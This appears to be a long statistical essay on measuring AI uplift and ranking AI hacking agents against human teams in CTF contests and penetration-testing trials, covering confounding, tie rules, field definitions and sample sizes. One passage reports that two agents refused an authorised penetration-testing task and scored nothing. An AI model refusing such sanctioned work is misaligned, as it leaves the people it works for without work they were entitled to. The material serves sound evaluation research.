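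Tang and colleagues sorted participants by skill in their live campus contest. Before it began, the 41 players who would have an AI assistant reported how much they knew about the contest topics and how many security challenges they had solved with AI.

| | Little AI experience | More AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Low contest skill | 85% solved one challenge or none | 64% had intermediate to high scores; 91% solved several challenges |
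| Higher contest skill | 2 of 3 people solved one challenge or none | Generally the highest scores |

Tang and colleagues take this to mean that skill with AI partly made up for weak contest skill. In the chat logs, people with more AI experience used deliberate prompting strategies more often (66 per cent against 23 per cent), which may be why. They also succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks with a known outcome, against 27 per cent for the others.

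But the study had no control group, so it cannot show how much AI raised anyone's score. Its measure of AI experience also partly reflects security skill, because anyone who has solved more than five security challenges with AI has some experience with them, however they rate their own knowledge of security.

The group sizes are also a problem. The paper's table of participants lists 22 of the 41 as having low contest skill and 22 as having little AI experience. If only three people combined higher contest skill with little AI experience, 19 must have been low on both. That leaves three with low contest skill and more AI experience, and neither 64 nor 91 per cent is possible in a group of three. This calculation is not in the paper. Tang and colleagues may have used different cut-offs for this analysis, but until readers know the group sizes, they should treat the percentages as rough.

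Basque and colleagues found no link between experience of using AI for reverse engineering and either comprehension rate (p = 0.25) or solve time (p = 0.41). The two studies may not conflict, because contest players had to write their own prompts. In the reverse-engineering study, the researchers had written most of the prompts and people used the free chat box only 75 times, so prompting skill had little chance to affect the results.

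Neither study directly tested how well people used AI. Basque and colleagues asked how often participants used it, but frequent users aren't necessarily skilled. The amount of use during a trial is also a poor measure of skill. Two people in Yu and colleagues' trial each used about 500 million tokens, but one scored 12 points and the other 135. Giving everyone a short AI-assisted task unrelated to hacking before they are assigned to groups would measure the skill more directly.

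Researchers can also try to make participants' AI skills more equal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work, gave all participants four hours of training with language models before randomizing who could use them.

### Tiers cut from the final ranking

The timing of the sorting matters even more than the method. With tiers fixed beforehand, a trial can measure uplift for skilled people in three steps:

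1. Before the task, researchers label each person a novice or an expert. AI cannot affect a label that already exists.
2. They randomly give AI to half of the people in each tier, so experts with AI and experts without it are alike on average.
3. Everyone does the task. The average difference between the two groups of experts is an estimate of the uplift for experts.

Such a trial shows what AI does for each tier, but not whether expertise itself causes the difference between tiers. The trial does not assign expertise at random, so experts may also be older or more patient than novices.

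Now suppose researchers have no labels, so they use the final ranking and call the top third of each group skilled. Everyone in the control group's top third got there without AI. In the AI group, some people may be in the top third only because AI helped them, and some skilled people may have fallen out of it because AI misled them. The full groups were alike, but their top thirds may contain different kinds of people, so the difference between the top thirds no longer measures the uplift for skilled people.

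Dividing the data by something the treatment could have changed is a common mistake in experiments, according to *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018). Asking people to rate their skill after the contest is risky for the same reason, since someone who did well with AI may feel more like an expert. Excluding people for poor results can also distort the comparison. Basque and colleagues dropped three of 51 participants after seeing their submissions, which is probably too few to matter much.

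An example with six invented participants shows how large the error can be. Each group has one person with high skill, one with medium skill and one with low skill. The numbers in brackets are the scores the people with AI would have had without it, which nobody can observe.

| Participant | Skill before the contest | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | High | 10 | |
| Ben | Medium | 6 | |
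| Cal | Low | 2 | |
| Dee | High | (10) | 8 |
| Eli | Medium | (6) | 7 |
| Fay | Low | (2) | 12 |

AI lowered the score of Dee, the skilled person who used it, by two points and raised the score of Fay, the least skilled person who used it, by ten. But an analyst who compares the best score with AI, Fay's 12, with the best score without it, Ana's 10, would conclude that AI adds two points for skilled people. The same analyst would estimate an uplift of five for the least skilled by comparing the lowest scores, Eli's 7 with AI and Cal's 2 without it.

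Sorting participants by skill labels assigned before the contest gives the correct results of −2, +1 and +10. Comparing the groups rank by rank gives +2, +2 and +5. Both sets average +3, so checking the overall average would not reveal the mistake.

If the two groups are otherwise alike, comparing their best scores can overstate AI's effect on Dee's score but never understate it, because Dee's score with AI can't be higher than the best score in the AI group. Comparing the lowest scores can only understate how much AI helps the weakest participants.

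In a small trial, chance can outweigh this. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the best score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that AI lowers top testers' scores by 23 points. The tester who scored 158 must belong to one of the other two pairs, and the 23-point gap depends almost entirely on that tester having been assigned to work without AI.

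In contests, AI users and other competitors may also differ from the start, so comparing them can overstate or understate AI's effect. Groups such as the top 5 per cent in the NeuroGrid contest are defined by score, and the highest scorers were not necessarily the most skilled beforehand.

### When comparing the top scorers works

Comparing the top of one group with the top of the other would correctly measure how much AI helps top performers if the groups were alike and AI did not change how people rank. Economists call the second condition rank invariance. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) writes it as Y₁ = g(Y₀). In a hacking trial, Y₀ would be a person's score without AI and Y₁ the same person's score with it. The function g can have any shape as long as it never falls when Y₀ rises.

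AI can still help some people more than others. Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay had scored 11, 9 and 8 with AI, ranking in the same order as without it. The rank-by-rank differences would be +1, +3 and +6, and each would be that person's true uplift.

*Heterogeneous Earnings Effects of the Job Corps by Gender Earnings* (2019), a study of an American job-training programme, counts this among the strong assumptions that researchers need to work out individual effects from such data. Without it, they can still compare the scores at a given percentile in each group. If the 90th percentile in a randomised trial is 12 with AI and 10 without, AI raised it by two points. That result describes the spread of scores and doesn't show that people who would have been at the 90th percentile without AI gained two points.

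A weaker assumption, rank similarity, allows luck to change people's ranks. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) defines it as similar people having the same chances of reaching each rank with the treatment as without it. Rank similarity would also fail if AI consistently moved good prompters up the ranking.

That seems likely in hacking, because skill with AI and skill in security don't always go together. The five novices among the ten fastest AI users in the reverse-engineering study fit this explanation, although some of them may have been fast without AI too. Researchers can check this by testing the same people with and without AI and comparing each person's two ranks. They would also need some people to do two tasks without AI, to see how much ranks change anyway.

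## Ranking an AI system in a field of human competitors

When an AI system enters a hacking contest, it gets a place on the scoreboard like any human team. Developers often convert that place into a percentile rank, the share of the field that the system beat, because "better than 95 per cent of teams" means more to most readers than "19 of 20 challenges". The percentile can change a lot depending on how developers treat ties and which teams they count as the field.

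### The formulas

Let R be the system's place, where 1 is best, and let N be the number of entrants, including the system. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, place an AI system among human teams in machine-learning contests with the simplest formula:

100(1 − R/N)

Even a winner scores below 100 here, because the system is part of N and can't beat itself. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, compare the system only with the other entrants:

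100(N − R)/(N − 1)

This gives 100 for first place and 0 for last. Another common formula uses scores instead of places. If L entrants scored lower than the system, and T entrants (including the system) got the same score, it counts half of those tied:

100(L + T/2)/N

When nobody is tied, L is N − R and T is 1, and the formulas give these results:

| Place | 100(1 − R/N) | 100(N − R)/(N − 1) | Half of those tied |
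|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of 10 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 6th of 9 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| 20th of 403 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| 297th of 10,460 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |

The second row uses a real result reported by Anthropic, in which Claude came sixth of nine teams in a college network defence contest in March 2025. The first two formulas differ by at most 100/N percentage points, which is ten points in a field of ten but about a quarter of a point in a field of 403.

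Ties can matter much more, even in a large field. Suppose 100 teams enter a hard contest, and an AI system is among the 70 that solve nothing. If the scoreboard ranks all 70 at 31st, the first formula puts the system at the 69th percentile. If it ranks them all at 100th, the result is 0. Counting half of those tied gives 35, and counting all of them gives 70. SciPy, a widely used software library, offers four tie rules, so two analysts with the same scoreboard can easily publish different percentiles.

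When an AI system solves nothing in a contest, it is better to report that, along with the share of teams that also solved nothing, than to give a percentile rank. In April 2025, Claude and about 70 per cent of the teams solved nothing at PlaidCTF, an elite contest. Counting half of the tied teams as beaten would put Claude at about the 35th percentile, which suggests some ability although it showed none in the contest. That method is a sensible default for most scores, because it treats a tie as neither a win nor a loss.

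### The AI vs Human contest of 2025

The AI vs Human CTF ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March 2025. Its organizers were Hack The Box, which runs a hacking-training platform, and Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Teams attempted 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. The best AI entrant, an agent called CAI from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 19 and finished 20th.

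Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Palisade's paper on the event, report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. They describe CAI's result as top 5 per cent of the first group and top 13 per cent of the second. Other entrants published slightly different field sizes. The percentiles here use the first formula and are not the sources' own:

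| Field | Size | Percentile rank of 20th place |
|---|---|---|
| All registered teams | 403 | 95.0 |
| Field in a later paper from Alias Robotics | 163 | 87.7 |
| Field in Anthropic's account | 161 | 87.6 |
| Teams with at least one solve | 158 | 87.3 |

The result is nearly the same for all three smaller fields, but switching from any of them to the registration list changes it by more than seven points. The 245 teams that solved nothing account for the difference between "beat 95 per cent" and "beat 87 per cent".

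Some of those 245 teams probably never opened a challenge, so beating them is no achievement. Others may have tried for hours and failed, and leaving them out makes the human field look stronger than it was. If 50 of them tried, the right field would have 208 teams and CAI would be at the 90th percentile. Knowing how many tried would require logs of who opened the challenges. CTFtime, a website that rates CTF teams, counts only teams with more than zero points, so leaving out all 245 matches the custom among competitors. At PlaidCTF, the same rule would exclude Claude.

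Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) puts the number of active human teams at about 150, but also describes the AI teams as competing against "403 human teams". The 403 figure counts all registered teams, including the AI ones. The white paper from CyLab Academy makes the same mistake when it places the top AI team among 403 human teams.

The two organisers also give different counts for the AI entrants. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, but count six AI teams, presumably because Palisade ran two of the agents itself. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges.

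Anthropic's account, which places Claude 30th overall and fourth of eight AI teams, helps explain the gap. In Palisade's table, the agent in 30th place is named FCT and is the third-highest AI agent. If FCT was Claude, as the matching place suggests, the table omits an AI team that finished between 22nd and 29th. Every team in that range solved 19 challenges, so adding the missing team gives Hack The Box's figure of five of eight. This reconstruction does not appear in any of the three accounts, and it does not change CAI's place.

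Ties affected the ranking more than the missing team did. The scoreboard ranked teams by the number of challenges solved, then by speed. Palisade's table lists agents with 19 solves in 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd place, and an agent with 18 solves in 34th, so exactly 14 teams must have solved 19. Hack The Box reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, and those teams fill the places above CAI.

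The team in 33rd place solved only one fewer challenge than the winner. The 14 teams from 20th to 33rd place all solved the same number, but among the 158 active teams, 20th place is at the 87th percentile and 33rd is at the 79th. That eight-point difference is due entirely to speed. If the percentile ignores speed and counts half of the tied teams as lower-ranked, all 14 teams are at 83.5.

An AI team's speed can depend on the people running the system as well as on the system itself. The Anthropic researcher responsible for launching Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time, which would have raised its percentile among 161 teams from 81 to 86. Anthropic adds that Claude would then have been the top AI team, but this conflicts with Palisade's ranking, which put CAI 20th.

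Ties at the top have since become more common. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the 2026 BSidesSF contest and were ranked by speed. The winners ran several AI models in parallel, and the post, written by a competitor, concludes that beating such teams takes more and better agents and faster processors, which cost money. Readers could learn little from a percentile on that scoreboard about whether one of the 16 teams could solve harder problems than another.

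### The same system in different fields

Palisade chose the AI vs Human challenges with AI entrants in mind. Teams could solve all of them on their own machines, and Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its earlier agents would solve about half. The following week it entered agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest in which about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines.

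Palisade's version of Claude Code came 21st of 403 in the first contest, which is the 95th percentile. In Cyber Apocalypse a week later, it solved 5 of 62 challenges and came 2,496th of 8,129. That is the 69th percentile of all teams, or the 38th percentile of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov explain that their setup was not designed to interact with external machines. The agent ranked lower because the second contest tested this ability, which its tools barely supported.

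Another of Palisade's agents solved just two of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse. It finished ahead of 61 per cent of the more than 8,000 registered teams, but only 20 per cent of the active ones. An announcement could truthfully say that the agent outperformed most registered teams.

CAI, the best AI entrant, came 859th, ahead of 89 per cent of registered teams and 78 per cent of active ones. Petrov and Volkov write that it outperformed 90 per cent of humans, but the contest ranked teams. It had 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, an average of just over two per team. Beating a team of two is usually more impressive than beating both of its members separately, so a percentile of teams does not convert into a percentile of people.

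Anthropic's record in 2025 has the widest range of fields. It entered Claude in seven contests, of which five were about attacking or solving puzzles:

| Contest | Field | Solved | Final place | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March | Mostly students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 | 97 |
| AI vs Human, March | Open to anyone | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 | 81 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Strong CTF teams | 0 | Tied with about 70% of teams | Depends on the tie rule |
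| DEF CON qualifier, April | Top CTF teams | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Airbnb, June | Invited technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | 78 |

The percentiles are calculated from the rankings Anthropic reports. Among the 6,533 picoCTF teams that solved at least one challenge, Claude was at the 95th percentile. Someone who saw only that result would have expected Claude to be a very strong hacker, but someone who saw only its result at PlaidCTF, less than three weeks later, might have concluded that it could not hack at all.

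Between those contests, the challenges became harder and the competitors became better, and a percentile doesn't separate the two changes. Suppose a system solves 12 of 20 challenges. In a field of 200 student teams, 180 solve fewer, so the system is at about the 90th percentile. If 20 professional teams attempt the same challenges and all solve at least 15, the system comes last with the same score.

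The wording of announcements can hide this. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported in August that Claude had outperformed nearly all of its human competitors in basic hacking competitions. The word "basic" is essential, but readers are likely to forget it. Anthropic wrote that Claude often placed in the top 25 per cent. According to the published places, it did so in three of the seven contests. In two others, both in network defence, it came tenth of 28 and, as already mentioned, sixth of nine.

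Claude's percentile also depended on its tools. During picoCTF, it made its slowest progress when a researcher copied challenges into an ordinary chat window. It did far better with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security software. Its final rank combines results from several setups, so we can't tell from it how Claude would have scored using only one of them.

### Peak places and final places

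At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th of about 180 teams, dropping from the 98th percentile to the 78th. The early rank reflects how fast Claude solved the easier challenges, and the final rank reflects how many challenges it had solved by the end.

CAI's results show the same pattern, although for a different reason. Its developers often switched it off while human teams kept playing. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, list the best and final places it reached in five contests. Human teams competed in these four:

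| Contest | Field | Peak place | Final place | Percentile at peak | Percentile at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human | 163 | 6th | 21st | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th | 99.7 | 89.4 |
| Dragos | More than 1,200 | 1st | 6th | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st | 97.8 | 96.7 |

The percentiles use the first formula, and the Dragos row assumes 1,200 teams. (This paper has CAI 21st in the AI vs Human contest instead of 20th.) CAI's average percentile drops from 98.4 to 93.2. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a mean percentile of 99.04, but that figure is based on peak places and includes NeuroGrid, where CAI's opponents were other AI teams.

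Peak rank favors any fast starter, because the developer can choose which moment to report after seeing the system's rank over the whole contest. It also compares the system with teams that may not have started, since many of the 8,129 teams may have been asleep or at work three hours into a contest that lasts several days. But CAI's final rank in Cyber Apocalypse is unfair to CAI, which worked for three hours while its competitors had days.

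A fairer method than either would rank CAI's three-hour score against each human team's score after its own first three hours of work. Organisers would need activity logs to do this. Developers can also let the system run until the end, as Anthropic did at Airbnb.

An AI system's early pace may not predict how it would do with more time. In Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest, CAI entered on day 51 and worked for 24 hours over a 60-hour period. The paper estimates that it would have reached the maximum score after about 80 hours of elapsed time. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours and 14 more in the rest of its working time. If those first hours were all working time, its pace fell from about five challenges an hour to about one. The unsolved challenges were probably the hardest, so the pace might have fallen further.

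The Dragos contest, on industrial control systems, shows more clearly how stopping early affected the result. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI led between hours seven and eight of the 48-hour contest and that the researchers paused it at hour 24. By then, CAI had solved 32 of 34 challenges, but none in the last three hours or more. The winners solved 33. With more time, CAI could have solved at most two more challenges, one of which no team solved, so its final place is reasonably informative despite the pause.

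CAI placed sixth, but it finished level on 18,900 points with the teams in fourth and fifth and had reached that total before either of them. If speed alone had decided the tie, CAI would have come fourth. The likely explanation is that the published totals leave out deductions for hints. CAI's developers had used every available hint to test it with the kind of information that human analysts have. People also fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave CAI minimal hints of their own, so its rank reflects some human help.

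### Ranks from outside a live contest

An AI system can also be ranked against human competitors without competing live. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 26 challenges from the qualifying round of CSAW, a 2023 CTF, after the contest had ended, and compared its score with the original scoreboard. GPT-4 would have come 135th of 1,176 teams, ahead of 88.5 per cent of them.

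GPT-4 scored 1,319 points, 22 per cent of the best team's 5,967 on the same challenges. That was enough to beat almost nine-tenths of the field because the median team had only 225 points. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached the middle of the field with 235 points, about 4 per cent of the top score. Tan and colleagues warn that small differences in score can cause large changes in rank where many teams have similar scores. Here, GPT-3.5 and a third model, Mixtral, were 25 points and 25 places apart.

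Shao and colleagues recalculated the human scores on the same 26 challenges the model attempted, but the conditions still differed. The human teams had also spent time on challenges that the study excluded because they needed images or relied heavily on human involvement. The researchers also ran the model ten times on each challenge.

GPT-4 would have come 135th based on the 12 challenges it solved across ten runs. Its published success rates imply that a typical run solved only about eight, so a single run would probably have placed lower. (This calculation is not in the paper. The rates omit two forensics challenges, which could raise the figure to ten at most.) Human teams can also try again after a failure, so counting repeated attempts is not necessarily unfair.

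Tenzai, a company that builds AI agents for penetration testing, made a much stronger claim in a March 2026 press release. It said that its agent reached the top 1 per cent across six CTF platforms, including pwnable.tw, websec.fr and dreamhack.io. Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said that the agent outperforms about 99 per cent of participants, "more than 125,000 human experts".

If 125,000 is 99 per cent of the field, the whole field has about 126,000 members. These members are "participants" in one sentence of the release and "experts" in another. The release includes no place, score or field size for any of the six platforms, and no explanation of whether an account that never solved anything counts as a participant. If 60 per cent of accounts had no solves, the top 1 per cent of all accounts would be the top 2.5 per cent of active ones. Someone with accounts on three of the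 platforms might also be counted three times.

At least some of the six, such as pwnable.tw and websec.fr, are practice sites that stay open for years. A visitor who solved one easy puzzle long ago and never returned remains on the scoreboard, and the agent gets credit for passing them. In a timed contest, everyone at least has the same deadline. With many casual visitors in the field, an agent could rank in the top 1 per cent and still be well below the level of professional hackers. Tenzai's agent may also be as good as the claim suggests, but readers cannot check this from the release.

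Challenges that have been online for years raise another problem, because published solutions may be in the AI model's training data. Tenzai answers that many of the sites restrict access to solutions. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) says only that this was true of a portion of the challenges. Publishing the agent's results separately for the restricted challenges would show how much the others contributed to its overall results.

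### What percentiles are good for

Despite these problems, live contests have two advantages that are hard to get in other ways. Organisers usually write new challenges, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The date is also fixed, so developers can't keep improving the system until it gets a good result. Anthropic gives both as reasons for entering Claude.

Contests also provide human results at low cost. The prize pool for AI vs Human was $7,500, and 152 human teams solved at least one challenge, whereas Yu and colleagues had to recruit 40 people for eight hours each for their randomised trial. The prize money is not the full cost, because Hack The Box supplied the challenges and the platform. But hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and most of their human results would exist whether or not an AI system entered.

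An open contest also lets outsiders find a better way to use a model than the evaluator did. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks on which an early evaluation reported success rates of up to 40 per cent for GPT-4o. Five weeks of work on the agent's setup raised this to 92 per cent. In AI vs Human, Palisade's own custom agent solved 14 challenges, while several outside teams solved 19. One of those teams had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17. An evaluator working alone would probably not have discovered that such different amounts of work could produce the same score.

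A percentile has some advantages over a pass mark. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer it to counting medals because it changes gradually and uses the whole range of results, whereas a medal can depend on a tiny change in score.

Developers and organisers can fix most of the faults in this section by publishing more of what they already know:

- **The field.** Give the number of registered teams, the number that opened a challenge if the logs show it, and the number that solved at least one. Other AI entrants should come out of the field if the claim is about humans. Without them, Claude's 30th place in AI vs Human put it ahead of about 83 per cent of active human teams, instead of 81 per cent of all active teams.
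- **The entry rule.** Readers need to know whether the contest was for students, professionals or anyone, how large teams could be, and whether human teams could use AI. The last point now matters a great deal: at a large Hack The Box contest in 2026, 33 of the top 100 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.
- **The time of the snapshot.** Use the final place for the headline, and give the hour of any earlier place and the system's own working time.
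- **The raw scores.** Publish every team's solves and times, or at least the system's score, the median and the maximum. Petrov and Volkov published the performance data from their event, so anyone can recalculate the percentile with a different field or tie rule.

A percentile from a small field also needs a statement of its uncertainty, because one or two different human entrants could move it considerably.

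CAI worked for the first three hours of the AI vs Human contest, an open 48-hour event. Its developers' paper, *CAI* (2025), says the system had minimal human supervision. CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, and came 20th. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Nineteen teams solved all 20, and CAI was the fastest of the 14 that solved 19.

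## What small and unequal groups can show

Replacing two of the 158 active teams in the AI vs Human contest could move an AI system's percentile rank by about one point. In a trial with 39 people per group, two more finishers would raise a group's completion rate by five points. In a comparison with ten professionals, replacing two of them could change by 20 points the share that an AI system beats.

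### An interval around an 18-point gain

In the RAND trial, AI access raised novices' completion of the easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how many novices took part and how many finished without AI. RAND's online summary gives neither figure, so the calculation here, which is not RAND's, assumes 39 novices in each condition and a 30 per cent completion rate without AI. Under these assumptions, about 12 of 39 people finish without AI and 19 of 39 with it.

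If a share p of a group of n people finishes, chance gives that share a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two separate groups add up. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one:

√(0.30 × 0.70/39 + 0.48 × 0.52/39) ≈ 0.109

The standard error is about 11 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −3 to +39 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true gain. This interval is compatible with AI slightly lowering novices' completion rate or more than doubling it.

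The interval depends on the assumed 30 per cent. If 5 per cent finished without AI and 23 per cent with it, the gain would still be 18 points, but the interval would run from about 3 to 33 and exclude zero, because results vary less when nearly everyone fails. Readers therefore need the number of people and finishers in each group as well as the gain.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial produces a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. With 39 people per group, a true 18-point gain would produce one only 38 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance, each group needs:

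n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52)/0.18² ≈ 111

The 1.96 comes from the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Under the stricter threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2.81 replaces 1.96 and each group needs about 190 people. Smaller gains take many more people to detect, and a gain of 9 points would need about 430 per group at the usual threshold.

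Low power also inflates the results that reach significance. With 39 people per group, a measured gain has to exceed about 21 points to be significant, so a true 18-point gain reaches significance only when the trial overestimates it. The significant estimates would average about 29 points. If researchers published only those, readers would think AI helped novices far more than it does.

### Comparing the gains of two skill tiers

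Technical participants gained 5 points on the same chain, 13 fewer than the novices. Suppose there were also 39 of them in each condition, and AI raised their completion rate from 50 to 55 per cent. The interval around the 13-point difference then runs from about −18 to +44, so the technical participants might really have gained more than the novices. Detecting a true 13-point difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 445 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,800 in total.

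Such a difference is called an interaction. According to the guidelines, measuring it as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people. Gelman (2023) adds in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that if the interaction is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes four times as many people again, or 16 times as many in total.

The multiplier of 16 depends on the assumed effects. It applies if one group gains 15 and the other 25. If they gain 10 and 30, the multiplier is four, and if they gain 0 and 40, no extra people are needed. RAND's estimates of 18 and 5 would give a multiplier of about three by the same reasoning, but both estimates could be far off, so a researcher planning a new trial should not rely on that figure.

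A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting AI's average effect has only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting an interaction half that size, such as a difference in how much AI helps novices and experts. In Gelman's simulation, the interactions that reached significance were on average estimated at more than three times their true size. If a small trial finds a significant difference of this kind, the estimate is therefore probably too large.

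Aguirre and colleagues also report that novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. They describe this result, too, as statistically insignificant. Only people who finished have a finishing time, so the speed comparison includes fewer people than the completion rates do.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

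According to *Replication of null results*, many researchers still treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect. Even a trial with 80 per cent power has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of the size it was designed to detect. The imagined trial with 39 novices per group would miss a true 18-point gain 62 per cent of the time, and would give a non-significant result about 95 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. A non-significant result is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI does nothing as if it adds 18 points, so it is weak evidence that AI does nothing.

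*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, describes better ways to show that an effect is absent. One is an equivalence test. Before the trial, researchers name the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 percentage points. They can conclude that AI makes no meaningful difference only if the whole confidence interval for the effect, usually the 90 per cent interval, lies between −10 and +10 points.

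This takes a large trial. If the true completion rate is 30 per cent with or without AI, each group needs about 360 people for an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. Showing that a model gives no meaningful uplift would take over three times as many participants as detecting an 18-point gain.

Trials that report no uplift are often very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A 2024 study with 15 teams found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). A laboratory trial that Anthropic reported in 2025 had eight participants and found "no evidence of uplift", without a statistical test. If four of the eight had AI and the only outcome was success or failure, the trial could have shown significant uplift only if all four people with AI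 succeeded and all four without it failed.

### Beating nine of ten professionals

Lin and colleagues chose only ten volunteers for their penetration-testing comparison. They recruited through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, asked about experience and certificates in a questionnaire, and paid each person 2,000 dollars. The participants had access to the university network of 12 subnetworks for four days and could spend up to ten hours actively working.

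The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that divides the job among sub-agents working in parallel. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from several companies. The researchers also tested six existing agents. Two of these, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled early, so all three scored nothing.

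The last column of this table, which is not in the paper, gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Agent | Score | Professionals outscored | Share of such professionals it might outscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
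| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

To see where the first interval comes from, let p be the share of all such professionals whom ARTEMIS would outscore. If ten of them take part at random, its chance of outscoring at least nine is:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

This chance is 2.5 per cent when p is 0.555 and lower when p is smaller, so the interval starts at 55 per cent. The upper end comes from the chance that at least one person beats the agent, which is 1 − p¹⁰. That chance falls to 2.5 per cent when p is 0.9975.

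The headline result could therefore have come from an agent only a little better than the median professional, or from one that almost no professional can beat. If ARTEMIS had outscored 90 of 100 people, the interval would run from 82 to 95 per cent.

The interval accounts only for chance in which professionals took part. It assumes they were a random sample, although they were volunteers recruited through referrals, and it treats the agent's score as fixed, although this version of ARTEMIS ran only once. Chance also affected the professionals' scores. The one in third place, with 90.0 points, noticed a vulnerable directory server but never returned to it. Another participant earned ten points for a similar weakness, which would have put the third-placed professional above ARTEMIS. (The winner earned at most four points for reporting a similar weakness, which would have fallen just short.)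 If ARTEMIS had beaten eight people instead of nine, the lower end of the interval would drop to 44 per cent.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for adequately powered hypothesis tests. They also point out that most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Their claim that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten participants is accurate, but showing that it outperforms 90 per cent of professionals would require many more participants.

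### Comparing the best of two groups

A professional still came first in that study. This is weak evidence that people were better, because there were ten professionals and only two versions of ARTEMIS.

Suppose that a group of m entrants and a group of n entrants are equally able, so that group membership has no influence on anyone's score. Before the contest, each of the m + n entrants then has the same chance of coming first, 1/(m + n), leaving ties aside. The chance that the winner comes from the group of m is the sum of its members' chances:

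m/(m + n)

If ten professionals compete against two equally able agents, a person wins 10 times out of 12 on average. If 90 human-only teams compete against 10 equally able AI-assisted teams, a human-only team wins nine times out of ten, and human-only teams take all three top places 73 per cent of the time. A journalist could then report that people had beaten AI, even though AI made no difference.

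The larger group's best score also tends to be noticeably higher. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 300, the best of 10 teams scores about 1,460 on average and the best of 90 scores about 1,740. Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, found that the expected best result rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, by about 0.7 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

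Men greatly outnumber women in chess. In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women. They calculated that the difference in the number of male and female players would produce 96 per cent of the observed gap between the two groups.

Group size doesn't always explain so much. *Anyone for chess?* (2026) analyses ratings above a high threshold for 14,671 men and 753 women and finds that the men's ratings are more spread out than chance would explain. The studies use different data and methods, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that the assumption of equal ability needs checking.

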